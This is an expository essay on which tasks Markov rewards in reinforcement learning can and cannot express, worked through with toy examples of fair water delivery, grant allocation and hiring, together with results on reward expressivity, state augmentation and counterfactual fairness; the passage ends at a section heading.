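# What Markov reward can and cannot express, and what follows for fairness

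## Rewards, policies and what it means to express a task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. In the standard setting it is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and the action taken there (and perhaps the next state), not on earlier history. To have an agent do a job, a designer must therefore translate the job into rewards of this kind. This is easy for winning a board game, where the reward can be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. Fairness is harder to translate. Some fairness requirements can be expressed directly as a Markov reward. Others can be expressed only if the designer changes the problem, for instance by giving the agent a record of the past, and still others provably cannot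 be expressed by any Markov reward.

### A tanker and two villages

The proofs are about Markov decision processes (MDPs), the usual model of acting step by step under uncertainty. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) define an MDP by six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor shrinks a reward for every step the agent waits for it.

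Suppose one water tanker serves a northern and a southern village. The state is the village where the tanker stands in the morning, and the action is the choice of village for that day's water. The tanker spends the night where it delivered, so today's action determines tomorrow's state. A coin toss decides where it stands on the first morning. The reward is the water delivered that day, in thousands of litres. It is 10 if the tanker serves the village where it already stands and 8 if it has to cross to the other village first, because crossing leaves less time for delivery. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

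A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. It is deterministic if it never randomizes, and stationary if it does not depend on the date or the history. Four policies here are both deterministic and stationary: "stay" (serve the village where the tanker stands), "always north", "always south", and "alternate" (switch villages every day).

The return of one run of events is the discounted sum of its rewards,

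G = R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …

and a standard agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π). "Stay" earns 10 every day, which comes to 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. "Always north" also earns 100 if the coin puts the tanker in the north. If the coin puts it in the south, the first day brings 8 and the rest brings 0.9 × 100, or 98 in all, so the expected return is 99. "Always south" earns 99 by the same sum, and "alternate" earns 80.

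So the agent stays put, and the village that lost the toss never gets any water. The agent has made no mistake, since a litre adds the same amount to its return in the north as in the south. A designer who dislikes this outcome will want to change the reward, and may naturally assume that some other reward must produce the behaviour she wants.

### The reward hypothesis

This assumption is called the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. Murphy (2024) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one takes goals and purposes to be. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out the axioms that a person's preferences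 must obey for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that the pursuit of reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that Silver and colleagues meant a single number by "reward", and disputed that a single number is a better general foundation than several separate ones.

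Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) take a milder position in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. They call the hypothesis one of the field's dogmas and ask researchers to notice which goals they rule out when they commit to a scalar reward. Knowing exactly how a reward and a policy combine into an expected return helps identify those goals.

### Expected return is linear

The occupancy measure of a policy records what share of its time, with later days discounted, the policy spends on each pair of state and action:

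ν(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to one. Now take the expected return, write each day's expected reward as a sum over state-action pairs of probability times reward, and collect the terms that belong to the same pair. What remains is

(1 − γ) J(π) = Σ ν(s,a) · R(s,a)

which is the inner product of the occupancy measure and the reward. (Skalse and Abate use the same identity without the normalising factor.) For the tanker the numbers are these:

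| Policy | In north, serve north | In north, serve south | In south, serve north | In south, serve south | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Always north | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 99 |
| Always south | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 99 |
| Alternate | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 80 |

The row for "always north" gives 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 = 9.9, and dividing by 0.1 brings back the 99.

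The identity is restrictive because a policy's expected return depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under every possible reward on those states and actions. Such ties are common. Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* goes through the proof that for any policy, even one that depends on the whole history, some stationary policy has exactly the same occupancy measure. In each state s, this stationary policy chooses action a with probability ν(s,a)/ν(s), where ν(s) is the total share of time the original policy spends in s.

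Under one rota, the tanker stays on the first day, crosses on the second, stays on the third, and so on. If it begins in the north, the deliveries run north, south, south, north, north, south, south, and no village waits more than two days. The recipe turns this rota into a daily lottery in which the tanker stays with probability 1/1.9, about 53 per cent, and crosses otherwise. Under the lottery, an unlucky village can go without water for a fortnight. Yet both schemes have an expected return of about 90.5 when the reward counts litres, and their expected returns are also equal under any other reward that depends only on where the tanker stands and where it delivers.

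Linearity also implies that some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal in a finite MDP. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided body, and each of its corners belongs to a deterministic stationary policy. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. If several corners tie, every point between them is also a maximum. In the tanker's case the polytope is a quadrilateral with one of the four policies at each corner, "stay" diagonally opposite "alternate" and "always north" diagonally opposite "always south". The reward determines which corner has the highest return, and the agent follows the policy at that corner.

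An agent that maximises expected return never needs to randomise, and a designer cannot choose a reward that makes it need to. When a policy randomises between two actions in some state, its expected return from that state is a weighted average of the two actions' expected returns. That average cannot exceed the larger of the two, and it equals the larger only if they tie. So if the mixture is optimal, each action is optimal by itself, and so is every other mixture of them.

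Skalse and Abate describe exactly which sets of policies a reward can pick out. A set of policies is the full set of optima for some reward if and only if each state can be given a non-empty list of permitted actions such that the set contains exactly the policies that keep to the lists. To show that such lists are sufficient, the proof constructs a reward that assigns 0 to permitted actions and −1 to all others. To show that they are necessary, it uses the fact that each action in a given state has the same future return under every optimal policy, so the actions that tie for best in each state make up that state's list.

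Their example is rock, paper, scissors, where no reward makes "play each with probability one third" the only optimal policy. In the tanker example, a designer might want the driver to toss a fair coin every morning. She can make the coin toss optimal by giving a reward of 10 for every delivery regardless of the crossing, but the same reward makes it equally optimal to send every litre north forever. An agent trained on that reward might happen to end up tossing the coin, but nothing in the reward would keep it from switching to another policy.

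### Three meanings of "express"

Which tasks a reward can express depends on what "express" means, and writers on the subject do not all mean the same thing by it.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward to the syntax of a language. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. Doubling every reward in the tanker problem, or adding 3 to every reward, changes all the expected returns but leaves the policies in the same order. On their account, a reward's meaning is the preference over behaviour that it induces. This doesn't settle how much of the preference the designer has to specify, or how much of it the reward has to match.

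The least she can ask is that one particular policy be optimal. If the policy is deterministic and stationary, a reward of 0 for the action it prescribes and −1 for any other always achieves this. Skalse and Abate call this version of the problem "rather trivial". She cannot always make it the only optimal policy, however. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, judge policies by their expected return from a fixed starting state, and describe a two-state environment where the agent never reaches the second state. Two policies that differ only in that state behave identically, so no reward can rank one above the other. This does not seem a serious limitation.

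Abel and colleagues' main proposal is more demanding. The designer specifies a set of acceptable policies, which are the deterministic policies that count as doing the job, and every policy in the set must score higher than every policy outside it. In the strict version, the acceptable policies must also tie for the optimum, while in the looser version their scores may differ. Markov reward cannot express some of these tasks. One example is the instruction to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, where any of the four directions will do.

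The tanker has a close relative of that task: pick one village and serve it every day, no matter where the tanker starts. The acceptable policies are "always north" and "always south", which sit at opposite corners of the four-sided figure. The diagonals of the figure cross, and from the table of occupancy measures one can read off where:

J(always north) + J(always south) = 1.9 × J(stay) + 0.1 × J(alternate)

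This equation holds for every reward because it holds for the occupancy measures themselves. The weights on each side add up to 2, so if both policies on the left scored higher than both policies on the right, the left side would be larger, which contradicts the equation. So no Markov reward expresses the task, even in the looser version. The designer could make either policy the unique optimum on its own, but she can't accept both while rejecting the other two.

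The most demanding reading is that the designer has a policy ordering, a ranking of policies from best to worst, and that expected return must reproduce all of it. Skalse and Abate prefer this reading because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, such as robotics, so a reward with the right optimum may still steer the agent badly among the imperfect policies that training does find. Similarly, Abel and colleagues describe a small grid world with a goal and a fire, where knowing the optimal policy is not enough to determine whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

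The tanker problem is small enough that we can count how often each reading succeeds. The equation above is the only restriction on the four policies' expected returns, so a designer can choose rewards that produce any values satisfying it.

| What the designer specifies | Possible tasks | Tasks that some reward expresses |
|---|---|---|
| One deterministic stationary policy as the unique optimum | 4 | 4 |
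| A set of acceptable policies that must tie for the optimum | 15 | 9 |
| A set of acceptable policies that must only beat the rest | 15 | 13 |
| A strict ranking of the four policies | 24 | 12 |

Under the strict version of the acceptable-set reading, reward cannot express either diagonal pair or any set of three, because a tie among three corners of the figure forces the fourth to tie as well. Under the looser version, it fails to express only the diagonal pairs. Among the rankings, the equation rules out the eight that place one diagonal pair wholly above the other and four of those that interleave the pairs. One of these four ranks "stay" first, then "always north", then "alternate", then "always south". If J(stay) is 1 and J(alternate) is 0, the right side of the equation is 1.9, but under this ranking the left side must be less than 1.

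These counts come from one toy problem, so the proportions shouldn't be generalized. Abel and colleagues prove the general result that, for both acceptable sets and policy orderings, there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward expresses the task. Abel and Ho informally restate this as true of *any* finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the others expresses any acceptable set. A Markov reward can fail to express a task when the right choice in one state depends on the choice in another.

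Abel and colleagues sampled random acceptable sets, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and more were inexpressible under the strict version than the loose one. This is evidence that inexpressible tasks are more than contrived corner cases, but it is weak evidence of how often a real designer would run into one, because people don't ask for random sets. A designer can check whether a particular task is expressible in a finite environment. The conditions for expressing a task are linear in the reward, so Abel and colleagues use linear programming to find a reward that works or establish that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

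The claim that "reward cannot express this" is therefore incomplete without a specific sense of "express". Failure to reproduce a policy ordering is the easiest kind to prove, but a reward may still exist that makes the top policy optimal. The impossible ranking above had "stay" in first place, and simply counting litres makes "stay" optimal. Failure to pick out an acceptable set is more serious, because any reward will either make some policies the designer rejects optimal or make some she accepts suboptimal. If what she wants is itself a lottery, no reward can make it the unique optimum.

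### Four kinds of fairness

"Fair" needs the same care as "express", because people use the word for requirements on quite different features of a decision. The tanker example is enough to show how these requirements differ.

Ex ante fairness concerns people's chances or expected outcomes before the uncertainty resolves. The "stay" policy is fair ex ante because the toss on the first morning gives each village an even chance of all the water, and so the same expected supply.

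Ex post fairness concerns what people end up with. "Stay" is about as unfair in this sense as a policy can be, because one village gets everything and the other gets nothing, whichever way the coin lands.

Comparative fairness concerns how one person's treatment relates to another's. If both villages must receive the same amount, however large or small, nobody can tell from the northern deliveries alone whether the tanker has followed the rule.

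Procedural fairness concerns how the decision is made. For example, a procedural rule might require the driver to settle the first morning by tossing a fair coin, or forbid him from considering how the villages voted at the last election. He can break such a rule even on a day when the water goes exactly where a fair procedure would have sent it.

These kinds of requirement overlap. Equal expected supply, for example, is both ex ante and comparative. But a single policy can meet one kind and fail another, as "stay" does. A villager who calls the tanker's schedule unfair and an official who calls it fair may therefore agree completely about where the water went.

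## Two applicants who must be treated alike

A council uses a program to decide on applications for home-insulation grants. Two households apply with the same income, number of children and type of draughty house. Nothing in the council's rules distinguishes them, so the council wants the same decision for both, which is a case of comparative fairness. It is willing to pay for both houses or for neither, but not for only one.

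The program reads the first application in state s₁ and the second in state s₂. In each state it can accept (A) or reject (R), and the second application arrives regardless of the first decision. The four deterministic policies are therefore AA, AR, RA and RR, where the first letter is the decision on the first application.

Suppose the reward is the net benefit of each grant in thousands of pounds. Insulating the first house is worth 3. The second house stands at the end of a long track, so the work costs more than it saves, and the grant is worth −1. A rejection is worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, AA returns 3 − 0.9 = 2.1, AR returns 3, RA returns −0.9 and RR returns 0. The agent therefore accepts the first household and rejects the second, which is what the council wanted to rule out.

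### Why changing the numbers does not help

Since the decisions don't affect the transitions, the return of each policy is the reward in s₁ plus the discounted reward in s₂:

V(AA) = R(s₁,A) + γR(s₂,A)
V(RR) = R(s₁,R) + γR(s₂,R)
V(AR) = R(s₁,A) + γR(s₂,R)
V(RA) = R(s₁,R) + γR(s₂,A)

The first two lines together contain each of the four rewards once, and so do the last two. Therefore

V(AA) + V(RR) = V(AR) + V(RA)

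for every reward the council could choose. (In the example, 2.1 + 0 = 3 − 0.9.) As with the tanker, the equation stops any reward from putting both policies on one side above both policies on the other, so no Markov reward on these states expresses the task. A reward that also depends on the next state does no better, because the next state is the same after either decision. And if AA and RR tie for the optimum, the equation forces AR and RA to tie with them, which leaves the agent free to do anything.

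Suppose the council settles for a reward that makes AA the only optimal policy. The equation then gives V(RR) = V(AR) + V(RA) − V(AA). Since V(RA) is below V(AA), V(RR) must be below V(AR), and by the same reasoning below V(RA). So any reward that puts one equal treatment alone in first place puts the other last, with the two unequal treatments in between. An agent that ends up with the second-best policy will therefore treat the households unequally. Of the 24 strict rankings of the four policies, a reward can produce only eight, compared with twelve in the tanker problem.

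The council wanted a reward that rules out the mixed decisions and leaves the agent to choose between accepting both and rejecting both. It could still work out that accepting both (2.1) beats rejecting both (0) and reward only that, but this reward would be right only for these two houses. If the second grant were worth −5, accepting both would return −1.5 and rejecting both would be better, so somebody would have to notice and rewrite the reward.

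### The XOR task

The main example in Abel and colleagues' 2021 paper has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. They compare the task to the logical function XOR, or "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. If we swap the names of the two actions in one state, their task becomes the council's.

The same difficulty arises in Abel and colleagues' grid task, "always move in the same direction", where the state is only the agent's position. Their post for general readers uses a similar task, going all the way round a grid either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the agent was already going, and the agent's position doesn't include that, just as the second household's file doesn't include the decision about the first.

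In the paper, a designer, Alice, must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through reward alone. She can specify the task as a set of acceptable policies or an ordering of policies, as in the tanker example. The ordering may be partial, so she need not compare every pair. She can also give a partial ordering of trajectories, which are runs of a fixed number of state-action pairs. This lets her specify how the agent should reach a goal. For example, she might accept either reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps or reaching a subgoal in under twenty.

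The paper's Theorem 4.1, the impossibility result from the last section, covers all three types of task. The XOR task is enough to prove every part. It is both a set of acceptable policies and a policy ordering with two ranks. Each of its four policies produces one two-step trajectory, so it also gives an inexpressible ordering of trajectories.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues report in the *Appendix* to their paper that the XOR task stays inexpressible under every choice of transitions between the two states and every discount factor, so the trouble doesn't come from assuming that decisions don't affect transitions. Policy improvement, a standard fact about MDPs, explains why. If a policy is not optimal from every state, the agent can change its action in a single state and do better from some state without doing worse from any.

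Suppose some reward ranked AA and RR above AR and RA. Changing AA in a single state gives AR or RA, which score lower, so no such change improves AA and it must be optimal. RR is optimal for the same reason. Accepting and rejecting are then both optimal in each state, so AR and RA are optimal too, which contradicts the assumption.

A Markov reward can express a set of acceptable policies only if the set is connected, meaning that any policy in it can be turned into any other by changing one state's action at a time without leaving the set. The set containing only "accept both" and "reject both" fails this condition, because getting from one to the other requires passing through a policy that treats the applicants unequally.

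A rule that at least one household must get a grant is easier to express. The acceptable policies are then AA, AR and RA, and a reward of 1 for every acceptance ranks all three above RR. The strict version, which also requires the three to tie, still fails because any reward that makes them tie also gives RR the same value. Abel and colleagues use this pattern to prove that rewards can express more tasks under the looser version. The rule "same decision for both" fails under either version.

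### Testing a task before training

A designer can use Abel and colleagues' linear-programming test to check whether a Markov reward can express a new task, without devising a separate argument for each one. The unknowns in the linear program are the rewards.

It would be hopeless to compare the acceptable policies with all the others, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Abel and colleagues therefore use only what they call the fringe, the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable one in exactly one state. Any sequence of single-state improvements from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one must cross the fringe. So if every acceptable policy beats the whole fringe, it also beats everything beyond it. For twenty households that must all get the same decision, there are two acceptable policies and forty policies on the fringe, out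 of more than a million in total. (The appendix bounds the size of the fringe by the number of actions times the number of acceptable policies. This leaves out the number of states, but the corrected bound is still polynomial.)

In the strict version, the program requires the acceptable policies to have equal returns and every fringe policy to fall short by at least a margin ε, and then makes ε as large as it can. For the two households the requirements are

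V(AA) = V(RR)
V(AR) + ε ≤ V(AA)
V(RA) + ε ≤ V(AA)

Adding the last two lines gives V(AR) + V(RA) + 2ε ≤ 2V(AA), and the right side equals V(AA) + V(RR). The earlier equation then implies that ε cannot be positive, so no suitable reward exists. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2022) suggest in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* reading such a failure as a sign that the state may leave out something the task depends on.

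The test is efficient only if the rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that if rewards are limited to two values, such as 1 for thumbs up and 0 for thumbs down, deciding whether any reward can reproduce a given list of policy comparisons is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof turns a known hard logic problem into a reward-design problem. Each unknown reward represents a true-or-false variable, and each required comparison between policies represents a clause that the variables must satisfy.

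A reward that works in one environment may also fail in another. Theorem 4.7 concerns tasks that a reward can express in each of several environments, but that no single reward can express in all of them. In the paper's example, a coin toss sends the agent to one of two states, and the task is to take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second environment, these effects are reversed. An agent that does the task therefore settles in the first state in the first environment and in the second state in the second. If rewards depend only on the state, the first state must have the higher reward in the first environment and the lower reward in the second.

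This example depends heavily on the restriction to state-only rewards. If the reward may also depend on the action, Alice can reward the prescribed action in each state, which works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that there are similar failures for richer rewards, but they don't prove it. A designer who knows which environments she faces can put all their constraints into one linear program and find a common reward if one exists.

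### Sets of policies that lie far apart

For the random policy sets described in the last section, Abel and colleagues usually used an environment with four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a fixed, randomly chosen transition function. Each set contained two policies unless they were varying its size. They changed one feature at a time: the number of actions, the number of states, the discount factor, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the transitions, or the "spread" of the set.

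Spread measures how much the acceptable policies differ from one another. To control it, the researchers picked a random reference policy and made others from it by giving the action in each state the same chance of being replaced with a random one. As that chance rose, the share of expressible sets fell. They call this perhaps the most striking of their trends, but warn that the trends probably depend on the environments they chose.

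The direction of the trend, at least, should not depend much on the environment, because connectedness explains it. Reward can express a set of two policies only if they differ in a single state. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, and each differs from eight others in a single state, so a pair drawn uniformly at random has a one in ten chance of meeting this condition. "Accept everyone" and "reject everyone" differ in every state, the most that two policies can differ. The requirement to treat everyone alike is therefore among those that reward is least able to express.

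In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn from a reward built by their method. They used the grid with the goal and the fire again, made the agent sometimes slip sideways, and specified two acceptable policies that are very cautious near the fire. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, quickly found one of the two under the constructed reward. Under the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. This is unsurprising, because the constructed reward already contains a lot of information about which policies are acceptable, but it shows that the method can be useful in practice.

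### Two rewards instead of one

Several rewards together may express a requirement that a single reward cannot. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives the agent a list of rewards and a threshold for each. A policy is acceptable if its expected return for each reward reaches the corresponding threshold. This is the feasibility test of a constrained MDP, without a further return to maximise.

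For the XOR task, Miura needs two reward functions. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 in both, while action 2 gives 1 in the first and −1 in the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return under the first function is 10 for a policy that always takes action 2 and 0 for one that never does. The return must be at least 2 under the first function and at least −8 under the second. Because the second return is the negative of the first, the first must lie between 2 and 8. Only the two policies that use each action in exactly one state meet both thresholds.

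The council can do something similar. The first reward is 1 for accepting the first household and −1/γ for accepting the second. Dividing by γ cancels the discount. The second reward reverses the signs, and both thresholds are 0. AA and RR have a return of 0 under both rewards, so they pass. AR has returns of 1 and −1, and RA has returns of −1 and 1, so each falls below one threshold.

Plotting the policies on a square shows why two rewards succeed where one fails. The horizontal axis is the probability of accepting the first household, and the vertical axis is the probability of accepting the second. The four deterministic policies are the corners, and the two that treat the households equally are diagonally opposite each other. One reward with one threshold divides the square along a straight line, and no straight line has both equal corners on one side and both unequal corners on the other.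 Two rewards can mark out a narrow strip along the diagonal that joins the equal corners.

Miura gives general conditions in terms of convex hulls. The convex hull of a group of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. One reward with a threshold is enough exactly when the hull of the acceptable policies does not meet the hull of the unacceptable ones. In the council's case the hulls are the two diagonals, which cross in the middle, so one reward is not enough. Several rewards are enough exactly when no unacceptable policy lies inside the hull of the acceptable ones, and then the designer needs at most one reward per unacceptable policy. Deterministic policies are always at corners of the set of possible occupancy measures, so the designer can pick out any set of them with some list of rewards, provided that no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as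 an unacceptable one.

This result is about separating deterministic policies, but an agent that has to meet thresholds may well randomise. The program could toss a fair coin once and give both households the same answer, or toss it separately for each and treat them unequally half the time. Both schemes accept each household with probability one half, so both sit at the centre of the square, on the line between AA and RR. No number of Markov rewards and thresholds can therefore allow one scheme and exclude the other.

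The agent might end up there if the council maximises net benefit, keeps the two thresholds, and adds a budget of one grant per pair of households on average. The best option is then to accept each household with probability one half, for a return of 1.05. A stationary policy does this by tossing a separate coin for each household. Their chances are equal, which is fair ex ante, but half the time only one of them gets a grant.

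One could instead rank several rewards by priority, so that a lower reward matters only between policies that tie on all the higher ones. In their comparison of ways to represent goals, Abel and Ho (2026) cite 2025 work by Shakerinava and colleagues on such lexicographic goals and class them as more expressive than a single Markov reward. They don't help the council, because if neither unequal treatment is to outrank an equal one on the top reward, the equation implies that all four policies tie on it. The same argument then applies to each lower reward in turn.

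### Recording the first decision

The main reply to this is that the council has described the situation badly. What the program should do with the second application depends on what it did with the first, so the first decision belongs in the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, makes the same diagnosis in terms of axioms, showing that a Markov reward requires a condition called temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, putting the same event before two possible futures may shrink the preference between them by a discount, but may not reverse it. Equal treatment does reverse it, because accepting the second household is better than rejecting it if the first was accepted, and worse if the first was rejected.

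The council's preference is coherent because it satisfies the four classical axioms of expected utility. It can be represented, for example, by a utility of 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Bowling and colleagues note that these axioms already guarantee a reward that depends on the whole history, though computing it may require remembering all of that history. Here the program only has to remember one decision. Bowling and colleagues also report that Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, resolved the XOR example with a simple procedure for constructing states.

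For the two households, this state augmentation splits s₂ in two. The program enters one version after accepting the first household and the other after rejecting it. The reward is 1 if the decision in s₂ matches the first decision and 0 otherwise. Both equal treatments now have a return of γ and both unequal treatments have a return of 0, so the reward expresses the task even in the strict sense.

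The earlier impossibility proofs no longer apply because the first decision now affects which state comes next. The agent can also now follow a policy of copying whatever the record contains. The policies "accept the first, then copy" and "reject the first, then copy" both treat the households alike and differ only in the action taken in one state, so the set of acceptable policies is connected.

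The council can add this matching bonus to the original net benefits. With a bonus of 10, the agent's return is 11.1 for accepting both applicants, 9 for rejecting both and at most 3 for treating them differently, so it accepts both. If the second grant is worth −5, the return from accepting both falls to 7.5 and the agent rejects both. The same bonus works in both cases, and the agent still chooses between accepting both and rejecting both by their net benefit. The bonus must be large enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain from treating the applicants differently, which means above 1 in the original case and above 3.3 when the second grant is worth −5.

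*Reward Machines* (2020) presents this idea in general form. A small machine with a fixed number of internal states runs alongside the environment and changes state when certain events happen. The reward may look history-dependent from the environment alone, but it is Markov once the machine's state is part of the description. The method covers rewards that depend on history only through a finite set of regular expressions, which are patterns that a machine with finite memory can recognise. "The first application was accepted" is among the simplest of these patterns. A machine with finite memory cannot recognise "Acceptances and rejections are equal in number, however long the queue", because the count can grow without limit. This problem becomes serious for long allocations.

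More recent work offers other ways to keep track of the past. Abel and Ho describe 2025 research by Ávila Pires and colleagues in which the agent keeps a running total, or stock, as part of its state and can aim to keep that total within a range. The council could use a total that goes up when the first household is accepted and down when the second is, and ask for a final value of zero. Another 2025 study on their list, by Davidson and colleagues, represents goals as small programs that produce rewards.

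However, adding memory can make learning harder. Abel and colleagues doubted that it is reasonable to learn from rewards based on general histories, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. Recording one decision only doubles the number of states that follow it. But suppose the council sorts applicants into ten categories and wants the same decision for everyone within a category. For each category the record must show accepted, rejected or not yet decided, which makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible records to combine with every application. A learner that treats each combination separately has to learn the same thing thousands of times. Someone also has to decide what goes into the record. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove observed in *Rewarding Behaviors* that it is often difficult to design by hand a state space that holds the right amount of history. They proposed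 attaching rewards to formulas of a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time.

The matching reward can also harm the second household. The program decides on the first application before it reads the second, and the reward then commits the program to the same answer, even if the first decision was a mistake.

The remedy also assumes that both applications occur in the same run. Each application might instead be its own run, in which a coin toss determines which household's file arrives, the program decides, and the run ends. The expected return is then the average of the returns for the two files, and the same equation holds with equal weights in place of 1 and γ. Recording earlier decisions within a run doesn't help, because each run has only one decision. The council would have to join the two runs into one, or have its offices share a record that lasts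 from one run to the next. Neither is possible when the comparison is with someone who never applies, such as the same applicant with a different sex or ethnicity.

Miura's thresholds apply to expected returns, which average over all the runs, so two thresholds can require the program to accept both households at the same rate even if their files never appear in the same trajectory. But the thresholds can only control the rate. A program that tosses a coin for each file meets both thresholds, yet it may still give one household a grant and reject the other.

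## A hiring rule that must ignore a protected attribute

A delivery company uses a program to screen applicants for an early shift. Each file gives the applicant's postcode, north or south of the river, and ethnic group, blue or green. No bus crosses the river before six, so people from the south tend to arrive late. The company therefore allows the program to use postcodes, but forbids it to use ethnicity. The ban on ethnicity is a requirement of procedural fairness because it concerns how the program decides.

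In the files used for training, everyone from the north is blue and everyone from the south is green. Two quite different rules then fit the training files equally well:

| File | Share of applicants | "Reject this postcode" | "Reject this group" |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, blue | 50% | Hire | Hire |
| North, green | 0% | Hire | Reject |
| South, blue | 0% | Reject | Hire |
| South, green | 50% | Reject | Reject |

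Suppose each application is a separate run, and the reward is 5 for hiring someone from the north, −2 for hiring someone from the south and 0 for a rejection. Both rules have an expected return of 2.5, which is the highest possible. Their expected returns are also equal under every other reward, because they choose the same action in every state that occurs and so have the same occupancy measure.

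A reward that depends on the whole history can't separate the two rules either, because every sequence of files and decisions is equally likely under both. Adding memory to the state, setting thresholds on expected returns and scoring the outcomes non-linearly all fail for the same reason. The rules differ only in how they would treat a green applicant from the north or a blue applicant from the south, and no such person has applied.

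This is a practical version of the unreachable-state example from Abel and colleagues. They note that an axiom in Pitis's 2019 work on rational preferences explicitly rules out caring about what a policy does in a state it never reaches. In hiring there are good reasons to care, because as soon as a green family moves north, one rule hires its members and the other turns them away.

The problem is easier if all four kinds of file occur. Ignoring ethnicity then means treating blue and green applicants from the same postcode alike, which is the same as the council's problem with the two households. A single reward still fails, but a pair of thresholds works. If p is the share of files that are northern and blue, and q the share that are northern and green, the company can give a reward of 1/p for hiring a northern blue applicant and −1/q for hiring a northern green one. The expected return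 is the difference between the two groups' chances of being hired, and two thresholds can hold it at zero. The southern files need a similar pair. But the weight 1/q grows as northern green applicants become rarer, reaching 1,000 when they are one in a thousand, and no weight works if there are none.

### Restricting what the program may use

The company can instead remove ethnicity from the files. With four kinds of file and two decisions, there are 16 deterministic rules, and only four of them ignore ethnicity. A program that reads only the postcode has to follow one of those four (or a lottery among them), whatever the reward. It will treat a green applicant from the north exactly like a blue one, even though it has never seen a green applicant from there. The restriction works even though the two rules could not be distinguished by reward, because it narrows the set of policies before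 they are compared.

The restriction also doesn't lower the maximum return here, because "reject this postcode" already achieved it. But the restriction doesn't change any decisions in the training population. The program still rejects every green applicant, and since postcode reveals ethnicity perfectly, it can sort people by ethnicity without reading that attribute.

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) discuss this weakness of deleting the attribute, an approach they call fairness through unawareness. In one of their examples, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. If the insurer looks only at car colour, it will overcharge them. In a linear model, adding race as an input removes the problem, because the insurer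 can then work out how much of the preference for red is due to aggression.

Their alternative is to ask what the decision would have been if the same person had belonged to another group. To answer this, one needs a causal model, which has three ingredients besides the decision Ŷ: the protected attribute A, the other observed facts X, and background factors U that none of the observed facts cause. Equations describe how A and U produce X. The decision is counterfactually fair if, for every applicant with X = x and A = a,

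P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every decision y and every other possible value a′. The arrow means that we set the attribute to the given value and let everything it causes change with it. Both sides are about the same applicant, whose actual file tells us what we know of U.

Suppose the company introduces a driving test on which blue applicants score 10 points above their skill because their schools offer coaching. A green applicant scores 60. The calculation first infers her background factor, a skill of 60. It then changes her group to blue, keeps her skill the same, and recomputes her score as 70. If the pass mark is 65, the program rejects her but would have hired her had she been blue, so the rule is unfair even though it doesn't use ethnicity. A rule that hires everyone with a skill of at least 55 is fair.

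However, the program needs each applicant's ethnicity to apply that rule, because it must subtract 10 points from the blue scores. Only the quantity on which the decision finally depends has to be free of the attribute's influence. Kusner and colleagues prove that any decision is counterfactually fair if it depends only on things that the protected attribute doesn't cause, directly or indirectly. If ethnicity influences where people live, this condition excludes the postcode too, even though the company only cares about the buses. Path-specific versions of the definition permit some causal routes and forbid others, but somebody has to decide which routes are acceptable.

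Silva, who co-wrote the original definition of counterfactual fairness, describes it in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) as a constraint that filters the information available to a predictor. The constraint doesn't specify what the predictor should aim for, and a program that tosses a coin for each applicant satisfies it. A company therefore still needs a reward to choose among the fair rules. Silva adds that the definition, by design, leaves out decisions in which one person's result depends on another's, such as when there are fewer jobs than suitable applicants.

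### The law-school experiment
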